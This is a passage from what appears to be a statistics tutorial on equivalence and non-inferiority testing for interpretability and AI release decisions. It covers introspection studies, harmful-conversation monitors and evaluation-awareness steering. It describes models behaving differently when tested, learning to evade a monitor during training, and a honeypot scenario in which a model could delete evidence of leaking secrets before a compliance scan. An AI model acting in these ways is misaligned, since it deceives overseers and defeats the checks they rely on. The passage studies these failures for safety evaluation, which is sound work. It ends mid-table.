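Suppose the evaluator removes five attention heads from her circuit and wants to know whether the smaller circuit works as well as the original. She runs both on 1,000 new prompts and counts how often each gives the right name. Only the original is right on 52 prompts, and only the smaller circuit is right on 48. The smaller circuit's score is therefore 0.4 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, and a significance test gives a p-value of 0.69.

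The two circuits may not perform equally well. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 1.6 points, so removing the heads may have lowered performance by more than 2 points. As with Shi and colleagues' test, the lack of a significant difference may reflect too few data. A standard equivalence test therefore starts by assuming that the difference is too large to ignore, and passes only if the data are good enough to reject that assumption.

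### Two one-sided tests

The evaluator first chooses a *margin* $\delta$, the largest difference that she is willing to treat as negligible. Here it is 2 percentage points. If $\Delta$ is the true score of the smaller circuit minus that of the original, she tests two null hypotheses:

$$H_0^-: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_0^+: \Delta \ge \delta$$

Under $H_0^-$ the smaller circuit is at least 2 points worse, and under $H_0^+$ it is at least 2 points better. Rejecting both leaves only differences of less than 2 points in either direction. With an estimated difference $d$, the test statistics are

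$$z^- = \frac{d + \delta}{\text{SE}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z^+ = \frac{\delta - d}{\text{SE}}$$

and each must exceed 1.645 to reject its hypothesis at the 5% level. Statisticians call this procedure *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. Its overall p-value is the larger of the two.

The same rule can be written as a condition on an interval. The two statistics exceed 1.645 when

$$d - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

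The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The test therefore passes exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate to 10%, because the true difference can't be below −2 and above 2 at once. If the smaller circuit is really 2 points worse, falsely claiming equivalence requires wrongly rejecting $H_0^-$, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is also valid, but it amounts to testing at the 2.5% level.

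The table shows three possible results for the evaluator. In each, the circuits differ on 10% of prompts.

| Prompts | Difference | Standard error | p-value against zero | 90% interval | TOST p-value | Verdict at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.69 | −2.04 to 1.24 | 0.055 | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | −1.22 to 0.42 | 0.0007 | Equivalent |
| 25,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.47 to 1.13 | under 0.0001 | Equivalent |

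With 1,000 prompts the interval extends slightly past −2, so she can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. With 4,000 prompts and the same estimate, she can claim equivalence. With 25,000 prompts the smaller circuit is significantly better than the original, perhaps because the removed heads interfered with the others. The improvement is still well within the margin, so she can also claim equivalence.

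Showing equivalence can take a lot of data. If the two circuits performed equally well, the evaluator would pass the test only 28% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 98% of the time with 4,000. She would need about 2,100 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. With fewer than about 680, she could not pass even if the observed difference were exactly zero, because the interval would extend past the margin.

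### Non-inferiority tests

If the evaluator does not mind the smaller circuit being better, she needs to reject only $H_0^-$. This is a *non-inferiority* test, and the circuit passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −2.

Her original pass mark also fits this form. Full recovery is 1, so a mark of 0.85 allows a shortfall of up to 0.15. On her first 100 prompts, the shortfall was 0.13 with a standard error of 0.025, which gives an upper bound of 0.171. The bound is above 0.15, so she had not shown that the circuit was good enough.

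*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives an example with real data, though it studies training rather than model internals. It fixed its margin before collecting any data, even pilot data. It trained some copies of a small coding model with rewards from tests that accept certain wrong programs, and others with rewards from stricter tests, then compared their pass rates on 292 tasks outside the training set. The null hypothesis was that the faulty tests lowered the pass rate by at least the margin of 1.5 percentage points. The estimated drop was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. Six ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07, all below the margin, and results for two other model families were also below it.

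The study describes this as a bounded effect rather than "equivalence at zero". With five seeds per training method, it could not reliably detect true performance drops between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

A non-inferiority test can also pass because neither method works. Here both methods improved on the untrained model, by about 2 points on average across the 292 tasks. But this makes the 1.5-point margin look generous, since a method could lose most of that improvement and still count as non-inferior. The upper bound of 0.75 is therefore more informative than the test result.

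### An equivalence test of introspection

Some proposals for overseeing AI systems rely on what models say about their own processing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether language models can tell that someone has altered their activations, using eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and questions from twelve benchmarks. In the main experiments, Ferrara altered the activations at layer 16, then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Ferrara paired each altered run with a *sham* run, which used the same question but left the activations unchanged.

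The shams are necessary because a model that always answers "yes" would detect every intervention. Ferrara therefore measured how well the answers separated real interventions from shams. If $H$ is the share of real interventions after which the model reports a change, and $F$ is the same share for shams, then for yes-or-no answers

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

A model that always says "yes" has $H = F = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

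#### The 0.15-point bound

The largest experiment had 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, and its AUROC was 0.5007. The models reported a change in about 16 more real runs than sham runs. The difference was statistically significant, so the result resembles the 25,000-prompt row in the table above.

Ferrara did not choose a margin. The study instead reports the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would pass:

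$$\delta_{\min} = |\text{AUROC} - 0.5| + z \times \text{SE}$$

At the usual 5% level ($z$ = 1.645), this is 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. The headline figure of 0.15 points applies at a much stricter level of 0.01%.

However, all 11,216 pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B (7,570 pairs) and Mistral-7B (3,646). The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs in total, so the results for the other six are much less certain. Phi-4, for instance, reported a change about 30% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.489 on 88 pairs. If the two answers in each pair were unrelated, the smallest passing margin for Phi-4 would be about 7 points. The Phi-4 data fit the general conclusion, but they can't support a bound near 0.15.

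The bound is also tight because the two models hardly varied their answers. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen never reported a change in either condition, while Mistral reported one in 95% of real runs and 90% of sham runs. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. If the models had answered "yes" at random half the time, the standard error would have been about 0.33 points, and the smallest margin at which the test passes would have been at least 0.55 points.

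Ferrara's scoring of unreadable answers affects the result more than sampling error does. The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unreadable. Ferrara also tried counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change, which moved *d′*, another measure of separation for which 0 is chance, from 0.004 to −0.122. The second value roughly converts to an AUROC of 0.48, which deviates from chance by more than ten times the 0.15-point bound. The value is negative because answers were unreadable more often after real interventions. Ferrara reasonably treats neither value as evidence of detection, but the bound holds only when pairs with an unreadable answer are dropped.

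#### The positive control and the probes

A null result is informative only if the method could have found an effect. As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations along 400 directions, then tested it on 100 new ones. The copy answered correctly in all 100 real runs and all 100 sham runs. With no errors in 100 trials, the true error rate in each condition could be as high as 3%. The control shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, at least for the kind of alteration in the fine-tuning data.

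Ferrara also checked whether the activations contained the information that the answers lacked. Ferrara trained linear probes to distinguish real from sham runs and tested them on 48 new examples per model. At layer 16, where the activations were altered, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. At layers 20 and 24, both models' probes made no errors.

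Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report, and that developers should check models' accounts of themselves against their activations. The results support this, but the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the intervention and the original models were not. The fine-tuned copy, which did have such training, performed perfectly. The original models may therefore have lacked training in reporting alterations rather than the ability to report them.

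#### A constant answer with varying confidence

Qwen2.5-7B is the hardest case for the study's conclusion. In the eight-model comparison, all its readable answers were that nothing had changed (94 real runs and 96 shams), so the AUROC of its answers was exactly 0.5. But its average stated confidence was 0.62 after real interventions and 0.86 after shams. Confidence alone separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723), which is 14.7 points above chance, about 100 times the 0.15-point bound.

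Ferrara's definition of the detection score allows either a yes-or-no answer or a stated probability. If the study had used the probability of a change, which is one minus the confidence in "no change", Qwen would have scored 0.647 instead of 0.5. The equivalence result therefore depends on the estimand, since it holds for the model's yes-or-no answer but fails once its stated confidence counts as part of the report. Ferrara acknowledges this and limits the null result to the yes-or-no answer, so the abstract's claim to have found "no such ability" is too broad.

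The confidence result has its own weaknesses. It is the largest of eight, though it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. More seriously, the 190 answers come from only 24 questions, each repeated with two seeds and two timings of the intervention. The models ran without random sampling, so many of the sham answers may be exact repeats, yet the interval treats all 190 as independent. If they contained only a quarter as much information, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80. The result needs replication on more questions before anyone relies on it.

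Another exception involves the type of alteration. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 shams and 6 of 90 targeted interventions, but in 38% of runs in which Ferrara added a random direction at the same layer. The sham and random-direction rates imply an AUROC of about 0.67 for telling the two apart. Ferrara reads this as a reaction to disturbance in general, not as awareness of the specific change. That may be right, but the reaction would still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model has been tampered with.

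A further experiment also altered attention heads and autoencoder features, at layers 8 to 31 in three models. The yes-or-no answers were again close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.504 on 1,113 pairs. Ferrara states that such results put a limit on what the tested models can report under the tested conditions, but don't show that the models lack all introspective access.

### How researchers choose margins

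*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* fixed its margin in advance, which has the same advantage as fixing a pass mark in advance. But a margin fixed in advance can still be the wrong size, because the right size depends on the decision at stake.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared a linear probe with a two-layer nonlinear one and found them equivalent across ten models, within a margin of ±0.03. The probes predict a model's errors from its activations and are scored by a correlation that controls for the model's output confidence. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as showing no usable signal and scores from about 0.21 as healthy. These levels are about 0.06 apart, so a difference of less than 0.03 could not move a model from one category to the other.

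The equivalence depends on which nonlinear probe Carmichael used. When he tuned its settings, it beat the linear probe in all 11 comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.067, and in eight of them by more than 0.03, so a tuned nonlinear probe may be better by more than the margin. The tuned probe still never reached 0.21 on the models without a usable signal, so Carmichael's conclusion about those models holds.

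Measurement noise is a poor basis for a margin because it determines which differences a study can detect, not which ones matter. If a researcher set the margin at twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, for example, the noisiest measurements would get the most lenient margins. In Carmichael's data, the standard deviation across probe seeds ranges from 0.001 to 0.032 depending on the model, so this rule would give margins from 0.002 to 0.064.

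Choosing the margin after seeing the results is riskier. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models towards or away from harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They built some steering directions from labels of the model's own behaviour and others from labels of a compressed copy's behaviour. Their main comparisons did not establish that either source of labels was better, or that the two were equivalent. They nevertheless concluded that the directions act alike, with effects differing by at most 1.8 percentage points.

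An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fit inside the margin, so a margin of 2 points chosen from that figure could still be too narrow, even though it contains every observed difference. A difference of 1.8 points passes at that margin only if its standard error is below about 0.12 points, which is almost certainly unattainable with the study's 40 test scenarios. Choosing the margin to fit the estimates also means the test no longer guarantees a 5% error rate, because the researcher could have picked a wider margin if the differences had been larger.

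The scale on which a margin is set can matter as much as its size. For Gemma-2-9B, Ferrara reports a *d′* of 0.53, which seems substantial, and an AUROC of 0.511, which seems negligible. Both describe the same 88 pairs, where the whole effect is two extra reports of a change. When a model almost always gives the same answer, *d′* magnifies small differences in its rate of "yes" answers. A margin of 0.05 would therefore be a very different standard on *d′* than on AUROC.

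### Exclusion bounds

Reporting the smallest passing margin, as Ferrara did, avoids the choice altogether. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did the same in a study of language models that score research proposals. They call the result an *exclusion bound*, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large, and they stress that it is not a declaration of equivalence. For a difference $d$, it is

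$$\delta_{\min} = |d| + 1.645\,\text{SE}$$

One of their experiments tested whether giving the old and new versions of a model the same facts would bring their scores closer together. The gap shrank by 0.060 standard deviations, with an exclusion bound of 0.143. Another experiment, on 33 proposals, estimated an effect of −0.082 with an exclusion bound of 0.427. Neither effect was statistically significant, but Zhang and Yang call the second result inconclusive because an effect of 0.4 could well matter.

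Every dataset has an exclusion bound, even an uninformative one. In the first section, a patch raised recovery by 0.30 on five prompts, with a standard error of 0.22. With a multiplier suited to five prompts, the bound is 0.78. "Equivalent to within 0.78" would be correct but uninformative, because recovery only runs from 0 to 1. A test that takes its margin from the bound can't fail, so passing it is no evidence that the effect is negligible. The bound only rules out larger effects, so smaller effects that would matter are still possible.

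Ferrara's bound is small enough that a separate argument can fill this gap. An AUROC of 0.501 means ranking only one more pair in every thousand correctly than guessing would, and Ferrara argues that no monitoring scheme could act on such a weak signal. This argument is convincing for a single yes-or-no answer, but it depends on how someone would use the answers, which the equivalence test does not measure.

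Publishing the bound lets readers apply their own margins. With 4,000 prompts, the bound for the evaluator's smaller circuit is 1.22 percentage points. A reader who can accept a loss of 1.5 points can use the smaller circuit on that evidence, but one who can accept only 1 point needs more data.

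## Setting the smallest effect that matters for a safety decision

The evaluator's data can show how much accuracy she might lose by removing five heads from her circuit, but not how large a loss she can accept. The *smallest effect size of interest* is the smallest effect that would change a decision or conclusion, and an equivalence test uses it as the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, argues that a theory can't be refuted unless someone specifies which effects would be too small to support it. The theory's defenders can always reply that the true effect was slightly too small for the study to detect.

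A margin can rest on five different grounds, which support different claims:

| Ground | How to set the margin | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Use a customary value, such as a *d* of 0.2 | Comparison with other work that uses the same value |
| Measurement noise | Use the smallest effect that the data can reliably exclude | A claim about what the study could have found |
| Controls | Pick a value between the effects of known inactive and known active interventions | A claim that something acts like an inactive intervention |
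| Link to behaviour | Convert a tolerable change in behaviour into the units of the internal measure | A claim that behaviour changes by less than that amount |
| Costs of error | Find the effect at which the expected harm equals the benefit | A decision |

### Convention

Researchers usually treat Cohen's labels for small, medium and large effects as a last resort, and Lakens accepts them as margins when nothing better is available. Their main drawback is that *d* depends on how much the scores vary. A *d* of 0.2 is a difference of 0.05 in recovery if the standard deviation is 0.25, but only 0.02 if it is 0.10, so a circuit with more variable scores gets a wider margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, recommends setting margins in raw units instead.

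A convention can be informative when it is based on long experience. Antibiotic trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points because the drugs have large effects compared with no treatment. Interpretability has no comparable record to base a convention on.

### Measurement noise

Noise determines which differences a study can detect, not which ones matter. Lakens nevertheless proposes basing the margin on what a study can detect when psychologists have no theoretical or practical basis for another. They work out how many participants they can recruit and set the margin at the smallest effect they could reliably exclude. With 100 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.41 standard deviations if the true effect is zero, so the margin is 0.41. Such a wide margin at least makes it obvious how little the study can exclude. Lakens is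 clear that falling within this margin doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

In a safety decision, this method gives evaluators a reason to test less, because using fewer prompts widens the margin. By the same 80% standard, the margin for the smaller circuit would be 2.9 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 5.9 with 250. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), rejects this practice for drug trials. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters to patients, the agency wants the applicant to say so rather than choose a margin the trial can meet.

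Noise does provide a sensible margin for checking an earlier study. Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach sets the margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is a *d* of 0.36 for a study with 20 observations. If a larger replication excludes effects of that size, the original study was too small to have found the effect reliably. This casts doubt on the original claim, though the effect could still be real and important.

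### Negative and positive controls

A researcher can also measure interventions whose effects she already knows. *Making two action heads agree* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) did this for robot controllers rather than language models. Each controller has two separate branches that describe a planned movement, one as joint angles and the other as positions of the robot's hand. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the branches may output paths on different sides. The team tested several ways of making the branches agree and measured agreement as the correlation between the two branches' sides, where 0 is chance.

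Some of these mechanisms should have no effect in theory, and the largest exclusion bound among them was 1.44%. The weakest mechanism the team treated as real had an effect of 5.93%. The team set the margin at 2%, between the two.

Sun and colleagues could not distinguish unnormalised effects within about ±0.003 from zero. When a controller uses both routes about equally often, a 2% margin corresponds to about 0.01 on the same scale, roughly three times that noise floor.

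However, any value between 1.44% and 5.93% would have separated the two groups, so the controls don't justify choosing 2% in particular. The controls that helped to justify the margin were also bound to pass it, so the test is informative only for other mechanisms. The controls show what an inactive mechanism looks like under this measurement, but they don't show how much disagreement between the branches is dangerous, and an effect of 2% could still matter to someone standing near the robot.

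The evaluator could do something similar by removing heads that play no part in the gift task, then removing the weakest head known to contribute. If removing the inactive heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points and removing the contributing head lowered it by 4, a margin of 1 or 2 points would separate them. A loss within that margin would mean the five heads she removed act more like the inactive ones.

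### A link to behaviour

The textbook chapter describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle. The theory was that the redness attracts men, so the smallest increase that mattered was one men could see. The researchers found an increase, but it was too small for the naked eye to detect, so the theory failed even though the effect was real.

A related method asks people whether they have noticed a change. In one study, volunteers filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and then said whether their mood had changed. Among those who reported "a little" change, scores had shifted by an average of 0.26 points on the positive scale and 0.28 on the negative one. Researchers testing a treatment meant to produce a noticeable improvement might therefore use 0.3 points as the smallest effect of interest.

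For model internals, the equivalent is to measure how much behaviour changes when the internal measure does. The evaluator could damage her circuit gradually and record both its recovery and how often it gives the wrong name. Suppose each drop of 0.05 in recovery produces one more wrong name per 100 prompts. If she can tolerate two more, her margin for recovery is 0.10. But this conversion is reliable only if recovery closely tracks behaviour, and for circuits it may not. In the comparisons by Geng and colleagues, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score often reproduced the model's answers less well.

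The behaviour must also be the one the decision concerns. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses correctly gave 0.069. A developer who wants to limit unsafe responses therefore can't set a margin using only the first probe's accuracy, because a better detector of harmful requests may be no better at predicting what the model will do.

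### Two margins in drug trials

Drug regulators combine several of these grounds. When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so companies compare a new drug with the existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins for such trials. M1 is the entire effect that the existing drug is expected to have over a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it cannot exceed M1.

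The FDA used this method to evaluate reteplase, a heart attack drug. In earlier trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA took the lower bound as M1. It judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

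M1 comes from data and protects against approving a drug that does nothing. Only M2 addresses how much loss matters, and setting it requires judgement. The guidance calls for a stricter M2 when failure is irreversible, as with death. It also acknowledges that trials of heart drugs rarely require a drug to keep more than half the benefit, because stricter margins would usually make the trials too large to run.

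The European Medicines Agency objects to justifying a loss of clinical benefit solely by the fraction of benefit retained, since losing half of a large benefit is still a large loss. Likewise, if an existing monitor catches 90 of every 100 harmful conversations, a replacement that kept half that benefit would miss 45 more.

These rules are only an analogy for AI. The FDA guidance covers whether drugs work and explicitly excludes their safety. Under the European draft, which does cover safety comparisons, the margin for those comparisons should have a clinical basis, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

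### The costs of error

An acceptable increase in risk depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Suppose a decision-maker has to clear a model for release or block it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence. Let $C$ be the cost of wrongly blocking a safe model and $L$ the cost of wrongly clearing an unsafe one. Clearing the model has an expected cost of $pL$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Clearing is therefore better when

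$$pL < (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{C}{C+L}$$

| Cost of wrongly clearing, relative to wrongly blocking | Clear only if the probability of being unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |

Medical researchers use the same formula. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

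The rule allows only two actions, but a developer can also delay a release, restrict access or run more tests. It treats models as either safe or unsafe, although harm comes in degrees. It measures each loss relative to the right decision. It also minimises the average loss, so someone who wants extra protection against disaster would choose a lower threshold.

It also needs a probability that the model is unsafe, which a p-value or a confidence interval doesn't provide. Suppose an evaluation passes 2.5% of unsafe models and 52% of safe ones. If a share $\pi$ of similar models is unsafe, the probability that a model that passes is unsafe is

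$$p = \frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + 0.52\,(1-\pi)}$$

This is 0.5% if one in ten such models is unsafe and 4.6% if half are. If $L$ is 99 times $C$, the threshold is 1%, so the same test result justifies clearing the model in the first case but not in the second.

#### Unknown costs

The main objection to the rule is that nobody knows $L$ or $C$ well. $L$ may include kinds of harm that have never happened, and $C$ includes benefits users would have had from a model they never got to use. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two, but plausible estimates of that ratio might run from 10 to 10,000, which puts the threshold anywhere between 9% and 0.01%.

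One response is to report the ratio of $L$ to $C$ at which the decision changes. A model with a 2% probability of being unsafe should be cleared if $L$ is less than 49 times $C$ and blocked if it is more. People who disagree about $L$ and $C$ can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. Similarly, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows the benefit of a diagnostic model at thresholds from 5% to 95%, because a single threshold would hide how much the result depends on how heavily each error is weighted. It chose 5% to 30% in advance as the range to interpret, which means weighting a missed cancer 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral at 5% and about 2.3 times as heavily at 30%.

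This doesn't help if $L$ is so large that the threshold falls below any probability that testing could establish. The rule then blocks every model, and a decision-maker who wants to approve one has to rely on another kind of evidence or reduce $L$, for instance by limiting what the model can do.

### A monitor for a million conversations

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe to flag harmful conversations. In testing, the probe caught 90 of 100 harmful conversations, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%, and falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones. The developer will run it on a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

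| | At the estimate (90%) | At the lower bound (83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 83 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 17 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged conversations for each harmful one they found. The number of false alarms is also uncertain. If the 1% false alarm rate was measured on 1,000 harmless conversations, its 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which means between 5,400 and 18,300 false alarms.

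Reviewing the alarms is worthwhile on average only if the benefit of catching one harmful conversation outweighs the burden of about 111 wasted reviews. A developer with few reviewers might raise the threshold and accept more misses, while one that fears a single catastrophic conversation might lower it.

#### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful conversations are, and it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that nobody would use. Here are two invented monitors that both have an AUROC of 0.98:

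| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses with 1% false alarms (about 10,000) | 10 | 50 |
| Misses with 6% false alarms (about 60,000) | 8 | 0 |

A is far better if reviewers can handle only 10,000 false alarms, but B catches everything if they can handle 60,000. Moving from A at 1% to B at 6% prevents 10 misses and adds about 50,000 false alarms, so B is better only if a miss is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An equivalence test on AUROC would show no difference between the two monitors, however narrow the margin.

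*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same point about medicine, where measures of how well a model ranks patients are not enough to judge its usefulness for a decision. It recommends *net benefit*, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by their relative harm. With $n$ cases and a threshold probability $p_t$, the formula is

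$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Li and colleagues combined a low-compute probe with slower safety judges. Sending only 35% of cases to the judges preserved 99% of the judges' AUROC. They note that AUROC measures how well the combination ranks cases, which is different from the share of unsafe cases it catches.

#### A margin from costs

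The monitor's figures can also provide a margin for replacing it, meaning the largest acceptable drop in the catch rate. Suppose a cheaper monitor would save $10,000 per million conversations, and each missed harmful conversation costs $5,000. The saving would offset two more misses. If 100 of the million conversations are harmful, the margin is 2 percentage points. If each miss costs $50,000, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. The number of test cases needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a tenfold error in the estimated cost of a miss changes that number a hundredfold.

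### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even one in 10,000 uses is too many. The earlier calculation for the evaluator's worst prompts can also put a limit on their rate. To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below $q$, she needs $n$ independent trials without a failure, where

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

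For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,400 if the plan allows one. Even with no failures in 30,000 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 100 failures per million uses.

A model also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

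The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 30,000 prompts come from 300 templates, with 100 prompts each, and failures on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for clustered prompts shows that they carry about as much information as 2,750 independent prompts, which is only enough to bound the failure rate at roughly 1 in 900.

A new failure on 1 in 10,000 prompts would lower average accuracy by only 0.01 points, one two-hundredth of the evaluator's 2-point margin. Two models could therefore easily pass an equivalence test even if only one had a dangerous fault. If the concern is rare failures, the margin should apply to their rate or to the expected harm (the rate multiplied by the severity).

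### The burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines who has to produce the evidence. In the FDA's non-inferiority trials, the burden is on the company, so an inconclusive trial counts against it.

Suppose the developer's monitor must catch at least 85% of harmful conversations. The interval of 0.83 to 0.94 includes 0.85, so the result is inconclusive. The monitor then stays in use if critics have to prove it inadequate, but not if the developer has to prove it adequate. Placing the burden on critics also rewards small tests, as it did with undecided circuits. If the monitor had caught 18 of 20 cases, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.97, which is wider and still includes 0.85.

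Setting the threshold according to how bad each error would be gives a reason to place the burden of proof on the developer when wrongly clearing a model is much worse than wrongly blocking it. The threshold is then low, so the model is blocked by default until the developer provides good evidence. When the two errors are about equally bad, as in deciding which of two circuits to study further, there is less reason to favour either side.

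The harms may also fall on different people. Suppose wrongly clearing a model would do 999 times as much harm to society as wrongly blocking it, but the developer would bear only 99 times as much. The developer's threshold would be 1%, while society's would be 0.1%. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer set the threshold, or at least to publish it before the tests. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, since it is hard to show that the results didn't influence the change.

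Even with the burden on the developer, poor testing can produce a false pass. Careless work in a drug trial can blur the difference between two drugs, which usually makes the trial less likely to show that one is better but can also make an inferior drug look non-inferior. The FDA therefore wants evidence of *assay sensitivity*, the ability of a trial to detect a real difference. A monitor test set of blatantly harmful conversations would have the same flaw, because a poor monitor would catch them as easily as a good one. The developer could check for this by including a deliberately weakened monitor and confirming that it scores lower.

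The opposing argument is that proof may be unattainable. A developer can't easily collect 30,000 independent trials of an attempt to cause a disaster, and blocking a safe model harms the people who would have benefited from it. These problems may justify accepting other kinds of evidence or a limited release, but not a wider margin, which would only make the same weak evidence look sufficient.

### Changed conditions

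A confidence interval estimates an effect under the conditions in which the developer collected the data. Drug regulators use the term *constancy assumption* for the belief that an old result still holds. The FDA's example is ACE inhibitors, a class of heart failure drugs. Early trials showed that they reduced deaths when added to diuretics and often digoxin. Other medicines have since become standard, so nobody knows whether adding an ACE inhibitor still has the same effect.

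Similar changes affect monitors whenever users behave differently or the developer updates the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, probes for harmful requests performed at about chance level on requests that mixed languages, and training the probes on ten languages didn't help overall. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor at chance level catches about 1% of harmful cases. If a fifth of the 100 harmful conversations mixed languages, and the monitor caught 90% of the others, it would miss 28, compared with 17 at the lower bound of the original interval. More test cases of the original kind would have narrowed that interval but wouldn't have measured how well the monitor works on mixed-language conversations.

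The FDA advises companies to adjust for specific, measurable differences between old and new conditions instead of automatically halving the estimated effect. For a monitor, that would mean estimating the catch rate for each language or type of request, then weighting each rate by how common that language or type is in actual use.

#### Training against the monitor

The interval can also stop being valid if the developer trains the model against the monitor. Suppose training continues until the monitor no longer flags any harmful conversations. In a favourable case, the 90 harmful conversations that the monitor could catch disappear, and the 10 that it missed remain. The model is now much safer, but the monitor's catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero. In a worse case, the model learns to behave just as harmfully in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. The monitor flags no harmful conversations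 in either case, so the developer can't tell from its output which one has occurred.

Selecting among models has a similar but milder effect. If a developer trains 20 models and releases the one with the fewest alarms, the choice favours models whose failures the monitor misses as well as models that fail less. Keeping a second monitor out of training and selection helps, if it doesn't miss the same failures as the first. The developer also needs to re-estimate the catch rate using harmful conversations with the retrained model. In the favourable case, only 10 of these remain per million, so finding 100 would take about ten million conversations and a way to recognise harm without relying on the monitor.

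## Evidence about internals in release decisions

Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of a developer using measurements of internals to assess a model before release. They appear in its system cards, which accompany each new model and describe its tests. Several cards include experiments on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic therefore suppresses the model's internal representation of being tested and measures how much more often it then misbehaves.

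The two fullest accounts, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, report the size of the change, but neither states in advance how large a change would have altered the release decision.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from interpretability research. During testing, the model often remarked that a scenario looked artificial. Anthropic compared autoencoder features in an early snapshot and the final model, and found that features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on tests of misbehaviour.

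It then picked 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. Researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every position in the text.

The main test used 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log.

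| Test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
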